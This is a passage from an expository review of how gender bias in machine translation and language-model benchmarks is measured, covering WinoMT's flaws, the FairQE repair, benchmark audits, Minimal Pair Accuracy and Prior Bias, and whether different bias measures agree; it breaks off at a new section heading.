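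Matched pairs rule out differences in the rest of the sentence, and Zaranis and colleagues used professional translations so that both versions would be good. They also repeated the test of stated gender on Google Translate's output, keeping only pairs with the correct genders and similar BLEU scores. All seven neural metrics still made more errors for women on average. But neither step shows whether the feminine words themselves sound less natural.

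Another of their comparisons, which scored feminine translations of sentences about women against masculine translations of the same sentences about men, gives a better indication. If feminine words were less fluent, they should lower the score here too. For CometKiwi 23 XL, the ratio of feminine to masculine scores in Arabic, German and Hindi was between 1.00 and 1.02. Jang and colleagues, using other sentences from the same test, found ratios of 0.98 to 0.99 for this metric when the source left gender open. In these languages, then, most of the penalty seems to come from the metric wrongly treating the masculine as the better match for a source that doesn't specify gender.

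However, at least some of the preference must come from the translated text alone. One of the metrics in GAMBIT+, sentinel-cand, scores a translation without receiving the source. It was trained on human ratings, and *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) describes it as a check on the methods used to evaluate metrics. It too scored the masculine higher for the most masculine jobs, but it scored the feminine slightly higher for nine of the ten most feminine ones. A general bias against feminine endings would not produce higher feminine scores for jobs such as midwife, so the likelier cause is how often a job and a gender appear together.

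None of these studies collected ratings of the two versions from native speakers who did not know what the test was about. Such ratings would be the most direct way to separate fluency from frequency, but they would not be conclusive, since people may give a translation with a woman plumber a lower score for the same reason that a metric does.

Most of the metrics scored neutral translations lower than gendered ones. This penalty is even harder to interpret, because the neutral versions often rephrase the sentence and so differ in more than gender.

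### An attempted repair

Jang and colleagues designed FairQE to correct an existing metric without retraining it. First, an LLM (GPT-4.1-mini) looks for words in the source that could affect gender in the translation. It then rewrites the translation in the other genders, including a neutral version where the source leaves gender open. The original metric scores all the versions, while the LLM gives its own score with instructions to watch for bias. The final score is a weighted average:

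final score = w × LLM's score + (1 − w) × metric's score, where w = B/(1 + B)

When the source leaves gender open, B is five times the gap between the metric's highest and lowest scores. A gap of 0.02 gives B = 0.1, so the LLM's score counts for 9% of the total. A gap of 0.2 gives B = 1, so the LLM's score and the metric's score count equally. When the source specifies the gender, B depends on how far a wrong version outscores a correct one.

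The table shows the feminine-to-masculine ratio for sources that leave gender open, where 1 means no preference.

| | Spanish | French | Italian | Arabic | German | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi 22 alone | 0.983 | 0.978 | 0.979 | 0.985 | 0.994 | 0.991 |
| With FairQE | 0.995 | 0.986 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

The average gap fell from 1.5% to 0.6%. When the source specified the gender, the share of pairs in which the correct version scored higher rose from 55% to 74% in Hindi and from 95% to 97% in Arabic. Neutral translations still scored about 2% to 3% below gendered ones.

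The LLM's score is also biased. Used alone, it had an average ratio of 0.983, slightly worse than CometKiwi's 0.985. The improvement came from combining the two scores.

Jang and colleagues also checked whether FairQE still agreed with human ratings. They used translations from 14 systems, in which experts had marked each error and its severity. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) calls this method the standard for testing metrics. CometKiwi scored 0.743 on a combined measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect, and 0.812 with FairQE. FairQE therefore did not make the metric less accurate, but fairness may not explain the gain. The same LLM, asked only to list translation errors, scored 0.830 despite having a stronger masculine preference than CometKiwi. The check also covered only English into German, the language in which CometKiwi already had the smallest gender gap.

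## What do bias benchmarks leave undefined?

Readers can interpret a bias score only if its makers explain which behaviour they object to and why. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that many gave no such explanation. They searched the field's main archive for "bias" and "fairness", followed citations to find more papers, and left out work on speech. Eight of the papers dealt with machine translation.

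For each paper, they recorded the problem stated as its motivation and the problem that its method measured or reduced. A paper could count in several rows, and the table leaves out surveys and general frameworks.

| Problem | Papers with this motive | Papers with a method for it |
|---|---|---|
| Allocational harm, such as unfair screening of job applicants | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harm, including unequal performance | 52 | 43 |
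| Questionable links between a system's behaviour and the language of particular groups | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |

The mismatch between researchers' stated motivations and what they measured is largest for allocational harm. Researchers often justified studying biased word associations by saying that these could end up in software that filters CVs, but hardly anyone measured what such software decided.

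About a third of the papers (32%) gave no apparent moral reason for their work, and many of these treated bias as a performance problem. In translation, for example, Saunders and Byrne wrote that translations are better for sentences about men and about stereotypical roles, without saying whom this hurts. Other papers mentioned a moral concern but left it vague. One warned of "scaling up social injustice" without defining it.

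Blodgett and colleagues ask authors to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. They discuss software that rates tweets in African-American English as more offensive than other tweets. Two papers on this software explained that it could get speakers' posts removed, give others a low opinion of the dialect, or make speakers change how they write. Blodgett and colleagues want even these papers to draw on research about how American schools and courts treat speakers of the dialect. They also want researchers to work with the people a system affects.

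Some translation researchers now explain why gender bias is harmful. Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2020), in *Neural Machine Translation Doesn't Translate Gender Coreference Right Unless You Make It*, listed several harms: translating a woman doctor as a man erases her, the user may seem to endorse a stereotype, and users get ungrammatical text.

Even when a paper explains why bias matters, its score may not fit the explanation. Kappl's "bias statement" cites research in which children felt more confident about untypical careers when job titles named both women and men. But Kappl's test checks whether the noun for one particular woman stays feminine, not how a language names a profession in general.

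### The audit of four benchmarks

*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) applied Jacobs and Wallach's measurement modelling to four English benchmarks. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs test whether a language model assigns a higher probability to a stereotypical sentence than to a contrasting one. WinoBias and Winogender, the two sources of WinoMT, test whether a program links a pronoun to the right person.

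The title refers to a StereoSet item that is supposed to test a racial stereotype. It begins "I really like Norweigan salmon" and offers two continuations, in which an exchange student is the star of either the art shows or the football team. The construct is poorly defined, since it is unclear which harmful stereotype the item tests or what a fair model would answer. The operationalisation also has faults, because the item misspells "Norwegian", treats a nationality as a race, and opens with an unrelated sentence about salmon.

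Four of the researchers drew up a list of such faults, then checked about 100 tests from each benchmark and all 120 Winogender templates.

| Benchmark | No faults | No faults, or only basic ones such as bad grammar |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, filling in a word | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, choosing the next sentence | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, where grammar identifies the person | 38% | 48% |
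| WinoBias, where readers need general knowledge | 22% | 28% |
| Winogender | 58% | 59% |

The results depend heavily on who checks the samples. An in-house editor later checked the same samples and found faults in at most seven of the 120 Winogender templates (6%), while the researchers had found them in 42%. The editor's published counts omit a few categories, and Blodgett and colleagues call them likely lower bounds. Still, the difference is so large that the figure for Winogender is not very reliable.

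The two checks of WinoBias are closer. In a sample of about 100 tests, the editor marked 28 as unnatural, 12 as ungrammatical and 10 as having an implausible version. Only one had a wrong or unclear answer.

Winogender's answers also seem sound. Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, who wrote the benchmark, showed each sentence to ten people. They report in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018) that the majority agreed with the intended answer in 718 of 720 cases.

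*WinoPron* (Gautam, Steuer and colleagues, 2024) reports other problems. Only four of the 120 templates use the pronoun as an object ("him"), while 89 use it as a subject ("he"). Seventeen percent of the templates also need other changes to work with "they", such as replacing "was" with "were", so the pronoun is no longer the only difference. On a repaired and extended version, nine systems scored about ten points lower on average. But the new version also has the pronoun "xe" and many more object pronouns, which the systems handle less well, so the drop does not measure how much the old faults had inflated scores.

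### Which faults reach WinoMT?

According to *Extending Challenge Sets to Uncover Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2021), 81.5% of WinoMT's sentences come from WinoBias and the rest from Winogender. If the rates in the audit hold for both sets as a whole, only about 35% of WinoMT's sentences come from tests without a fault. This estimate is rough because the audit did not cover WinoMT itself. Some of the faults also hardly matter in translation. For example, "The cleaner wrote to the manager and ask him for advice" is ungrammatical, but "him" still makes it clear that the manager is a man.

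Other faults matter more. For example, in "The supervisor berated the accountant for his poor behavior", WinoBias links "his" to the supervisor, although the accountant is the one who behaved badly. If WinoMT has kept that label, its software scores the translation on the supervisor's gender, which the sentence leaves open, and doesn't check the accountant's.

In another pair of sentences, a labourer persuades a clerk to give up because "he" or "she" was stronger. A system that translates the female labourer as masculine could be following a stereotype about labourers or one about strength.

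### American jobs and other people's stereotypes

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) introduced WinoBias in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*. They sorted 40 occupations by whether men or women held most of the jobs in American labour statistics. Under this rule, a saleswoman goes against the stereotype because 48% of salespeople were women, while a woman editor matches it because 52% of editors were. In six of the 40 occupations, the share of women was between 40% and 60%, which is weak evidence of any stereotype.

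Blodgett and colleagues doubt that American job statistics capture the stereotypes in English texts from around the world. Stanovsky and colleagues used the same stereotype labels, based on these statistics, for eight target languages, and *Gender Coreference and Bias Evaluation at WMT 2020* (Kocmi, Limisiewicz and Stanovsky, 2020) reused them for Czech and Polish.

Wrong stereotype labels shrink the stereotype gap if they are equally common on both sides of the comparison, just as wrong gender labels shrink a measured gap between men and women. A clear gap is therefore still good evidence that a system follows stereotypes. Comparing languages is riskier because the labels may fit some languages better than others. Amazon Translate had a gap of 22.3 points in Spanish and 19.0 in Arabic, and a difference that small could come entirely from the labels.

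Kappl replaced the American figures with German ones, in which men make up 77% of the category that includes managers. The German figures suit the German source sentences, but the test covers translation into seven other languages, including Arabic and Russian. The test also leaves 46 of its 288 sentences without a stereotype label, because employment statistics do not cover roles such as patient or visitor. National statistics may also be the wrong kind of evidence, since a stereotype is a belief about who does a job. The Hungarian survey by Farkas and Németh showed that such beliefs can differ from employment figures.

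### Jobs with only one usable form

Stanovsky and colleagues note that some job titles have no feminine form, and Kocmi and colleagues show how much this varies between languages. Kocmi and colleagues found that 16 words in WinoMT, including "engineer", "surgeon", "driver" and "scientist", have no feminine form in a Polish grammatical dictionary. Polish speakers can put *pani* ("Mrs") before the masculine word to refer to a woman. The test accepted this, but systems marked women as female in only 1.5% of these cases.

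Whether it is biased to use a masculine form for a woman engineer depends on what a system should do when ordinary usage is masculine. A translator who uses the masculine may be following convention, but a critic could reply that the convention is part of the problem. WinoMT's scoring is consistent with the critic's view because it counts the masculine form as an error, but its definition of accuracy includes no justification for this choice.

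Russian is even harder because the feminine word for "doctor", *vrachikha*, is considered rude, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* reports. Russian speakers therefore use the masculine *vrach* for women too, sometimes with a feminine verb. WinoMT's software checks only the noun, so a system could score higher for calling a woman *vrachikha* than for using the more polite *vrach*.

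Winogender's design creates a similar problem. Half of its sentences call the second person "someone", and in half of those the pronoun refers to that person. As a result, in 120 sentences with "he" or "she", the person to be scored is "someone", which has only one form in Spanish (*alguien*) and German (*jemand*).

Kocmi and colleagues dealt with some of these cases by hand. For Czech, they removed 470 sentences, including those about movers and guests, and counted words with identical masculine and feminine forms as correct. For Polish, they kept the 16 difficult words. These decisions are reasonable, but they make "accuracy" mean something slightly different in each language.

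### Two people and one pronoun

In one WinoMT sentence, a developer argues with a designer "because she did not like the design". WinoMT labels "she" as the developer and does not check the designer's gender in the translation. Saunders and colleagues realised that a system can therefore get a high score by giving both people the pronoun's gender.

They showed that this happens in practice. When they gave an English–German system extra training on 388 simple sentences with equal numbers of men and women, its WinoMT accuracy rose from 60.1% to 82.3%. But the gender given to the other person in each sentence, whom the pronoun didn't refer to, also matched the pronoun more often, by 27.4 percentage points. The system had partly learned to make everyone feminine whenever a sentence contained "she". *Target-Agnostic Gender-Aware Contrastive Learning for Mitigating Bias in Multilingual Machine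 Translation* (2023) found the same side effect in all the methods it compared, including its own.

Saunders and colleagues then trained a system on sentences about two people of different genders, with a tag after each person. They also tagged the correct person in the test sentences. This almost removed the side effect in German (1.1 points), but WinoMT accuracy was only 77.4%. Someone choosing a system by that accuracy would have picked one with a larger side effect.

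A system that translated everyone in a "she" sentence as feminine and everyone in a "he" sentence as masculine would get every gendered sentence right. Its gender gap and stereotype gap would both be zero, even though it never identified whom the pronoun referred to.

Scores in this format also reflect both bias and the ability to reason about pronouns. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found this kind of problem in BBQ, a widely used bias test. They ranked 53 models on 56 benchmarks, and the ranking by BBQ accuracy was more similar to rankings from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. They did not examine WinoMT, but many of its sentences also require readers to infer who did what.

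### What is the right answer for "they"?

Saunders and colleagues criticise tests built only on "he" and "she" for erasing people who use neither. Gautam and colleagues object that Winogender uses pronouns as a stand-in for social gender.

WinoMT includes 240 sentences with a neutral label, all from Winogender, but it is unclear what they are supposed to test. Researchers who have worked with WinoMT treat a sentence such as "The mechanic called to inform someone that they had completed the repair" in four different ways.

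| Researchers | Correct translation of "the mechanic" |
|---|---|
| Stanovsky and colleagues | a neutral form |
| Kocmi and colleagues | none, so they drop the sentence |
| *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* | masculine or feminine, ideally with equal probability |
| Saunders and colleagues | a new neutral form, for which they use a placeholder ending |

Each treatment implies something different about who the mechanic is. Either gendered form may be acceptable if "they" means that the writer does not know the mechanic's gender, but both are wrong if the mechanic is non-binary. A reader can't tell which is meant from the English sentence or from the label "neutral" alone.

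### One tally for several harms

WinoMT scores each translation as right or wrong and calculates all three of its measures from those scores. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) notes that checking a noun's gender against a pronoun limits the aspects of bias a test can detect. *Extending Challenge Sets* similarly criticizes scoring only job titles. To address this, it adds stereotypical verbs and adjectives, which brings the set to 70,686 sentences, but the score still depends on the job title.

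Kappl gives an example of what such scoring misses. Systems translated "teacher" into Spanish as *maestra* for women and *profesor* for men. Both words have the right gender, so both count as correct, but *maestra* usually suggests a primary school teacher and *profesor* often suggests a secondary school or university teacher.

Blodgett and colleagues also object that benchmarks give every test the same weight, however harmful the behaviour. In WinoMT, translating a female surgeon as male lowers a system's accuracy by the same amount as translating a male receptionist as female. Equal weighting is fair if the concern is mistranslation. If the concern is that women disappear from prestigious jobs, as in some bias statements, the first error should count for more. Nobody can adjust the accuracy figure for this without first deciding which concern it represents.

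### The case for a narrow test

A test can reveal a real failure even if nobody has fully defined gender bias. Translating a doctor referred to as "her" with *el doctor* is a mistake under any definition. Rudinger et al. and Zhao et al., who made the two English benchmarks, both say that their tests can show that a system is biased but not that it is fair.

Most of the faults in the audit do not undermine this limited claim. An awkward sentence is equally awkward with "he" and with "she", so awkwardness alone cannot easily explain why a system does worse with "she". The exceptions are faults that interact with gender, such as the labourer who was "stronger" or a job with no feminine form.

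Renduchintala and Williams narrow the claim further by measuring "gender errors in translation" instead of stereotyping. They class WinoMT as a test with no correct answer, which is unfair because a pronoun settles the person's gender in most of its sentences. But their own sentences, such as "My nurse is a good father", avoid several of WinoMT's problems. Each describes only one person, and translating "nurse" as feminine in this example is wrong regardless of what Americans or anyone else believes about nurses.

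Renduchintala and Williams use only masculine and feminine labels because, they say, none of their target languages marks other genders on job titles. The test therefore cannot measure how a system treats non-binary people.

It also excludes every sentence that leaves gender open, and results on sentences where gender is clear do not carry over to those. *Uncertainty Quantification* found that models that were good at following a stated gender did not necessarily remain uncertain when the source gave none. A method for reducing bias also affected the two kinds of sentence independently.

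A controlled test may not show how often a fault occurs in ordinary text. Zhao and colleagues swapped the genders in a standard collection of English texts and ran two of their pronoun-resolution systems on both versions. The systems scored only 0.5 and 1.0 points lower on the swapped version. On WinoBias, a controlled test, the same systems scored between 9 and 21 points higher on stereotypical sentences than on the others.

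Counting errors does not show why gender errors deserve their own test, since mistaking a singular for a plural is also a factual error. Renduchintala and Williams say that gender has "clear social consequences", and they link the larger drop in accuracy for women in typically male jobs to androcentrism, the habit of treating men as the norm. Both points are plausible, but they go beyond the narrow claim and need the kind of argument that Blodgett and colleagues asked for in 2020.

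## Do different measures of gender bias agree?

Measures of the same thing should rank systems in roughly the same order, a property called convergent validity in measurement theory. In translation, this is easiest to check in a series of three papers by researchers mostly at Tilburg University, who scored systems in several ways on sentences from WinoMT.

### Minimal Pair Accuracy and Prior Bias

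Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, started from a weakness in WinoMT's accuracy score: a system can choose the right gender without using the pronoun. For example, a system that makes every librarian feminine will be right whenever the librarian is called "she".

Nearly all of WinoMT's stereotypical sentences have an anti-stereotypical counterpart that differs only in the pronoun's gender. For example, "The chief gave the housekeeper a tip because she was helpful" and the same sentence with "he" form a minimal pair. There are 1,582 such pairs. Minimal Pair Accuracy (MPA) is the share of pairs in which the person the pronoun refers to is translated as feminine in the "she" sentence and masculine in the "he" sentence.

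A system that ignores pronouns and gives each job a fixed gender will get exactly one sentence right in every pair, so its accuracy is 50% but its MPA is 0. OPUS-MT, a freely available English–Italian model, comes close to this. It got 55.7% of the stereotypical sentences and 34.2% of the others right, but got both sentences right in only 6.1% of pairs. Most of those pairs (82%) were about jobs associated with women. The model sometimes followed "he" when the job was associated with women, but rarely followed "she" when the job was associated with men.

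In March 2026, Manna and colleagues added a neutral version of the sentences, replacing "he" and "she" with "they" and adjusting the verbs, as in "The developer visited the hairdresser because they needed to cut their hair." Their second measure, Prior Bias, is the split between masculine and feminine translations of these sentences. It describes a system's default and doesn't depend on a correct answer. It leaves out sentences in which the software finds no gender, so a system gets no credit for a neutral translation.

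A Prior Bias of 50% masculine does not prove that a system is unbiased. About half of the pairs concern typically male jobs and half typically female ones, so a system that always followed the stereotype would also score about 50%.

### Six systems in three orders

The table shows results for six systems translating from English into Italian. Llama2 is a general-purpose LLM, TowerBase is Llama2 with further training on multilingual text, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase with training on translation instructions. The other three are conventional translation models. Each value in the last two columns is the difference between two published accuracy figures.

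| System | WinoMT accuracy | MPA | Accuracy for men minus women | Accuracy on stereotypical minus other sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBART | 60.9 | 38.5 | 36.7 | 22.6 |
| TowerInstruct | 58.6 | 36.7 | 20.9 | 26.2 |
| NLLB-200 | 57.0 | 30.2 | 37.8 | 27.6 |
| Llama2 | 48.9 | 13.1 | 57.5 | 24.7 |
| TowerBase | 47.4 | 12.3 | 55.8 | 28.6 |
| OPUS-MT | 42.6 | 6.1 | 49.5 | 21.5 |

Accuracy and MPA put the systems in the same order, but the gap between men and women gives another order, and the stereotype gap a third. Spearman's rank correlation expresses how similar two orders are:

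ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of systems and d is the difference between a system's two ranks. The result is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. If a smaller gap counts as better, accuracy correlates at 0.71 with the gap between men and women. For accuracy and the stereotype gap, the differences in rank are 1, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 5. Their squares sum to 36, so ρ = 1 − 216/210 = −0.03.

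OPUS-MT causes most of that disagreement. Without it the correlation would be 0.70, though with only six systems, one unusual case can change the conclusion. Like SYSTRAN's German in 2019, OPUS-MT has the lowest accuracy and the smallest stereotype gap, probably because it rarely uses feminine forms.

The perfect agreement between accuracy and MPA is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both use largely the same sentences and the same software. When the software cannot find a gender, which happened in 9.4% of Llama2's translations and 12.8% of TowerInstruct's, the translation counts as an error in both measures. A fault in the software could therefore lower both scores.

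*Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* compared gender accuracy with measures based on a model's probabilities. One of these measures accounts for meaning, so it reflects gender in verbs as well as nouns. It ranked models much as accuracy did, with a correlation of −0.78 (lower values went with higher accuracy). A simpler measure, based on differences in log probability, did not correlate with accuracy. Ranking models by general translation quality partly matched ranking them by gender accuracy, so some of the agreement between gender measures may come from better systems doing better overall.

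### When the better system depends on the measure

In November 2026, Manna and colleagues applied both MPA and Prior Bias to newer models, and the two measures disagreed. In Spanish, TowerPlus adapted correctly to the pronoun in 87.0% of pairs, compared with 72.2% for GemmaX2. But when the pronoun was "they", TowerPlus used the masculine in 92.8% of cases, compared with 73.4% for GemmaX2. TowerPlus is therefore less biased on MPA, while GemmaX2 is less biased on Prior Bias if the standard is an even split.

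TowerPlus also had the higher MPA and the stronger masculine default in the other three languages. The table gives the masculine share for both models and for Gemma2, their shared starting point.

| Translation from English into | Gemma2 | GemmaX2 | TowerPlus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 85.7% | 78.1% | 89.1% |
| French | 83.7% | 73.0% | 90.6% |
| German | 86.1% | 69.1% | 89.4% |
| Spanish | 87.4% | 73.4% | 92.8% |

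Training on translation raised MPA in both GemmaX2 and TowerPlus, but it weakened the masculine default in GemmaX2 and strengthened it in TowerPlus. The TowerPlus result is a counterexample to the March paper's conclusion that training on instructions reduces the default. That paper had looked at one family of models, in which such training cut the masculine share from about 85% to 75%.

Which system gives more women a feminine form depends on how often the text states the person's gender. In a set of sentences that are all about women, TowerPlus would produce feminine forms for 87% of the women and GemmaX2 for 72% if every sentence stated the gender. If none did, the figures would be 7% and 27%. The systems would break even when about 57% of the sentences state the gender. These figures assume that each system gets a stated "she" right as often as it gets a whole pair right, and that when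 the gender isn't stated, it uses the feminine as often as it does for "they". The estimate is rough, because a system can fail a pair by getting only the "he" sentence wrong, but it shows why a user needs both the score on pairs and the rate of feminine forms for "they".

GemmaX2's lower masculine share could come from a weaker masculine default across all jobs or from using feminine forms for more nurses and housekeepers. The overall share doesn't show which, so it isn't necessarily a sign of fairer guesses.

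### Disabling attention heads

The November paper's experiment with attention heads suggests how a model can follow pronouns well and still have a strong masculine default. Manna and colleagues ranked each model's heads by their attention to the pronoun while the model wrote the job title, then disabled the highest-ranked head, the top two, and so on up to 20. At each step they compared the probabilities of the masculine and feminine articles, such as *el* and *la*. They used only pairs that the model had originally translated correctly.

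The table gives the Spanish results at the point where disabling more heads stopped making much difference.

| Model | Heads disabled | "She" sentences that switched to masculine | "He" sentences that switched to feminine |
|---|---|---|---|
| TowerInstruct | 6 of 1,024 | 74.7% | 6.2% |
| GemmaX2 | 17 of 672 | 51.1% | 5.0% |
| TowerPlus | 15 of 672 | 19.2% | 0.6% |

Disabling randomly chosen heads changed very little, so general damage to the model does not explain these results. If the pronoun works by correcting a masculine default, as Manna and colleagues suggest, training can improve the correction and raise MPA without removing the default.

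The experiment does not show that the models ignore "he". A model with a masculine default would write *el* whether or not it used the pronoun, so disabling the relevant heads would have little visible effect. Manna and colleagues also selected heads by their direct attention to the pronoun, and information can take other routes through a model. The effect on TowerPlus may be small because that model spreads information about gender more widely.

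### Do bias tests for language models agree?

Desai and colleagues made a much larger comparison in September 2026, using general tests of language models. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 for safety topics such as bias and privacy and 17 for abilities such as reasoning. They dropped four benchmarks on which the best models barely differed from the average model, and four on which the models' ranking depended on whether they used the right answer format. They then calculated the rank correlation between every pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks.

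Benchmarks for the same ability usually ranked models similarly. Correlations between benchmarks for the same safety topic were 0.29 lower on average, and those between bias benchmarks were often close to zero or negative.

Several bias benchmarks score gender and race separately. If these scores measured gender bias and racial bias, gender scores from different benchmarks should agree more than gender and race scores from the same benchmark. Desai and colleagues found the opposite. The average correlation between scores for different groups on the same benchmark was 0.72 higher than between scores for the same group on different benchmarks. The difference was 0.66 among models released before October 2024 and 0.78 among later ones, so the pattern is not limited to older models.

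The benchmarks use very different tasks. In BBQ, a model reads only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then answers questions such as who is strong. DecodingTrust-Fair has models predict from personal details whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, then compares the predictions across groups. GenMO checks whether a model's moral judgement of a short story changes with the main character's gender.

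In the gym example, the correct answer is that the question can't be answered. A model that picks John may be following a stereotype, but it may also be bad at noticing that information is missing. This could explain why BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks (the average correlation, ignoring sign, was 0.15 higher). The score therefore has poor discriminant validity. DecodingTrust-Fair had a similar problem with knowledge benchmarks. Models that knew more tended to get worse fairness scores, perhaps because they knew more about how income differs between groups.

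Developers rely on BBQ when they release new models. Desai and colleagues list 11 releases from April 2025 to March 2026. In that list, BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark reported for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6. A better BBQ score may partly reflect better reasoning.

None of the 56 benchmarks tests translation, so these correlations do not show how WinoMT would compare with, for example, a test based on Wikipedia sentences. Desai and colleagues also warn against treating disagreement as proof of bad tests, because good measures of different aspects of a concept may not agree. Their example is the Apgar score for newborns, which adds up five signs that do not have to rise and fall together.

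This caveat applies to translation. Following a stated "she" and choosing a gender when the text gives no clue are different behaviours, so the conflicting results for TowerPlus and GemmaX2 do not mean that MPA or Prior Bias is faulty. The caveat could also explain part of the grouping by benchmark, because a model that answers BBQ's gender questions without enough evidence may do the same with its race questions. In that case, the scores measure how models behave on BBQ's kind of question, and calling one of them simply "gender bias" is misleading.

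### Changing the wording or the format

Benchmarks differ in content as well as design. To separate the two, Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, presented the same 200 stereotypical statements in different ways to eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Twenty of the statements were about gender alone, and the rest covered topics such as religion, age and disability.

The researchers first asked each model whether it agreed with each statement, wording the question five ways without changing its meaning. The answer changed at least once in 17.1% of the 1,600 pairs of model and statement. Models can also change their answers when the question stays the same, so the researchers compared three wordings with three identical requests on a smaller set of statements. Answers changed in 10.5% of cases with different wordings and 6.3% with identical ones, so more than half of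 the inconsistency appeared even without a change of wording.

Changing the wording shifted each model's overall bias score by 5 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the models was more stable. Under four of the five wordings, at most 3.6% of model pairs were ordered differently from the overall ranking; under the fifth, 14.3% were. GPT-OSS 20B always had the lowest bias score, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from third to sixth place.

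Changing the format had a larger effect on comparisons between models. Gan and colleagues turned the same 200 statements into tasks in four styles, three of them modelled on BBQ, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Of the 28 pairs of models, nine changed order at least once. Some of these models had nearly equal scores, but five of the nine reversals were too clear to attribute to chance in the choice of statements. People who checked 200 of the 800 converted tasks found critical faults in 17, but removing those left all nine reversals in place.

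The format also affects what an answer means. In another experiment, models had to choose an answer and explain it. In 31.2% of nearly 8,000 responses, the choice counted as stereotypical, but a panel of three LLM judges decided that the explanation did not endorse the stereotype. A model can choose the less bad of two options without agreeing with it, so this result does not show whether the choice or the explanation is the better measure.

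A tester can reduce the problem without collecting more data. Gan and colleagues compared ways of allocating 200 responses per model, using the average over 360 prompts as the reference. Using one prompt for all 200 statements gave scores that were off by 10.6 points on average and put 20.6% of model pairs in the wrong order. Spreading the 200 responses at random over prompts and statements cut these figures to 1.9 points and 4.8%. The researchers chose the 360 prompts, so the reference is not the models' true bias. The result is still a reason for caution about studies that put every job into one sentence pattern, as Farkas and Németh did in Hungarian.

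### Rebuilding Winogender

In *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022) had made a similar check on Winogender, one of the two sources of WinoMT. They scored models by how often replacing "he" with "she" changed which person the model linked the pronoun to. They then changed the sentences in ways that should not matter. In one sentence, an engineer tells a client that "he" must make all "future" payments punctually. One new version replaced "future" with "upcoming", and another added that the client was someone "who just returned from the beach".

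The changes altered how the models ranked. A model based on SpanBERT looked less biased than the smallest version of UnifiedQA on the original sentences, but more biased when the sentences had an extra clause after the second person mentioned or an adjective before the job.

Selvam and colleagues found the same problem in BiasNLI, a test of about two million sentence pairs. A model reads that a doctor bought a bagel and has to judge whether it follows that a man bought one. The correct answer is that the first sentence neither implies nor rules out the second. Negating the verbs ("did not buy") cut one model's measured bias from 41.6 to 13.4 and changed its ranking relative to another model. Using a random tenth of the job titles could also change the ranking of three of the models.

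Some of the changes to Winogender may alter more than the wording. Describing the engineer as "cruel" could introduce its own gender associations and might affect which person a reader expects the pronoun to mean. Replacing "future" with "upcoming" is a cleaner test. The scoring also ignores whether the model identifies the right person, so a model that is easily confused by sentence structure can look biased. These English results don't show how much similar changes would affect WinoMT scores, but WinoMT's sentences require the same kind of reasoning about pronouns.

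### Bias inside the model and in its output

Researchers also measure bias inside a system, which is often easier than testing everything people might do with it. Early work used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) compares how similar groups of words are. Suppose male words have an average similarity of 0.30 to career words and 0.20 to family words, while female words have 0.22 and 0.28. The male words lean towards career by 0.10 and the female words towards family by 0.06, so the difference is 0.16. The WEAT score is this difference divided by the standard deviation of the lean across all the male and female words.

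Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether such scores predict bias in programs that use the embeddings. They raised and lowered the bias in embeddings and trained hundreds of models on them. Some models linked pronouns to people in English, which the researchers tested with WinoBias, and others detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets. The correlation between WEAT scores and the models' unequal performance was moderately high in a few set-ups but absent or negative in most. A developer could therefore improve the WEAT score without making the program fairer.

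Part of the mismatch came from comparing different biases. WEAT's standard lists contain words for careers, science and family, while WinoBias covers particular occupations. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT lists built from the words in each application's test. The correlation with WinoBias became moderate to high, but the correlation with hate speech detection remained little or none. Even embeddings with a WEAT score of 0, which means no measured bias, led to a difference of about 0.1 in F1 on WinoBias.

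In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), an internal measure correlated strongly with bias in an application when researchers calculated it on the application's own data, but not when they used WinoBias sentences (r² = 0.025, where 1 would be a perfect fit). *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reviews this work and says researchers increasingly treat bias as "a family of context-dependent measurements".

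The Tilburg papers show the same gap in translation. One attention head in Llama2 gave feminine pronouns an average weight of 0.11 on correctly translated pairs. In TowerBase, which had further training, the same head gave them 0.17, but MPA fell slightly, from 13.1% to 12.3%, and the masculine default hardly changed. The higher weight therefore does not seem to mean that the further training had taught the model to use "she". MPA rose to 36.7% only with the instruction training of TowerInstruct. The later experiment with disabled heads is better evidence about what a model uses, because it changed the internal signal and checked whether the translation changed too.

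## Do bias scores show who is harmed, and by how much?

Researchers usually justify measuring gender bias by pointing to the people it could hurt. If a bias score has predictive validity, a system with a worse score should hurt those people more, but very few translation studies have checked this with people. In the most direct test, *What the Harm?* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2024), 88 participants corrected machine translations to make them refer to women or to men, and the researchers recorded how much work this took.

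### Correcting translations for women and for men

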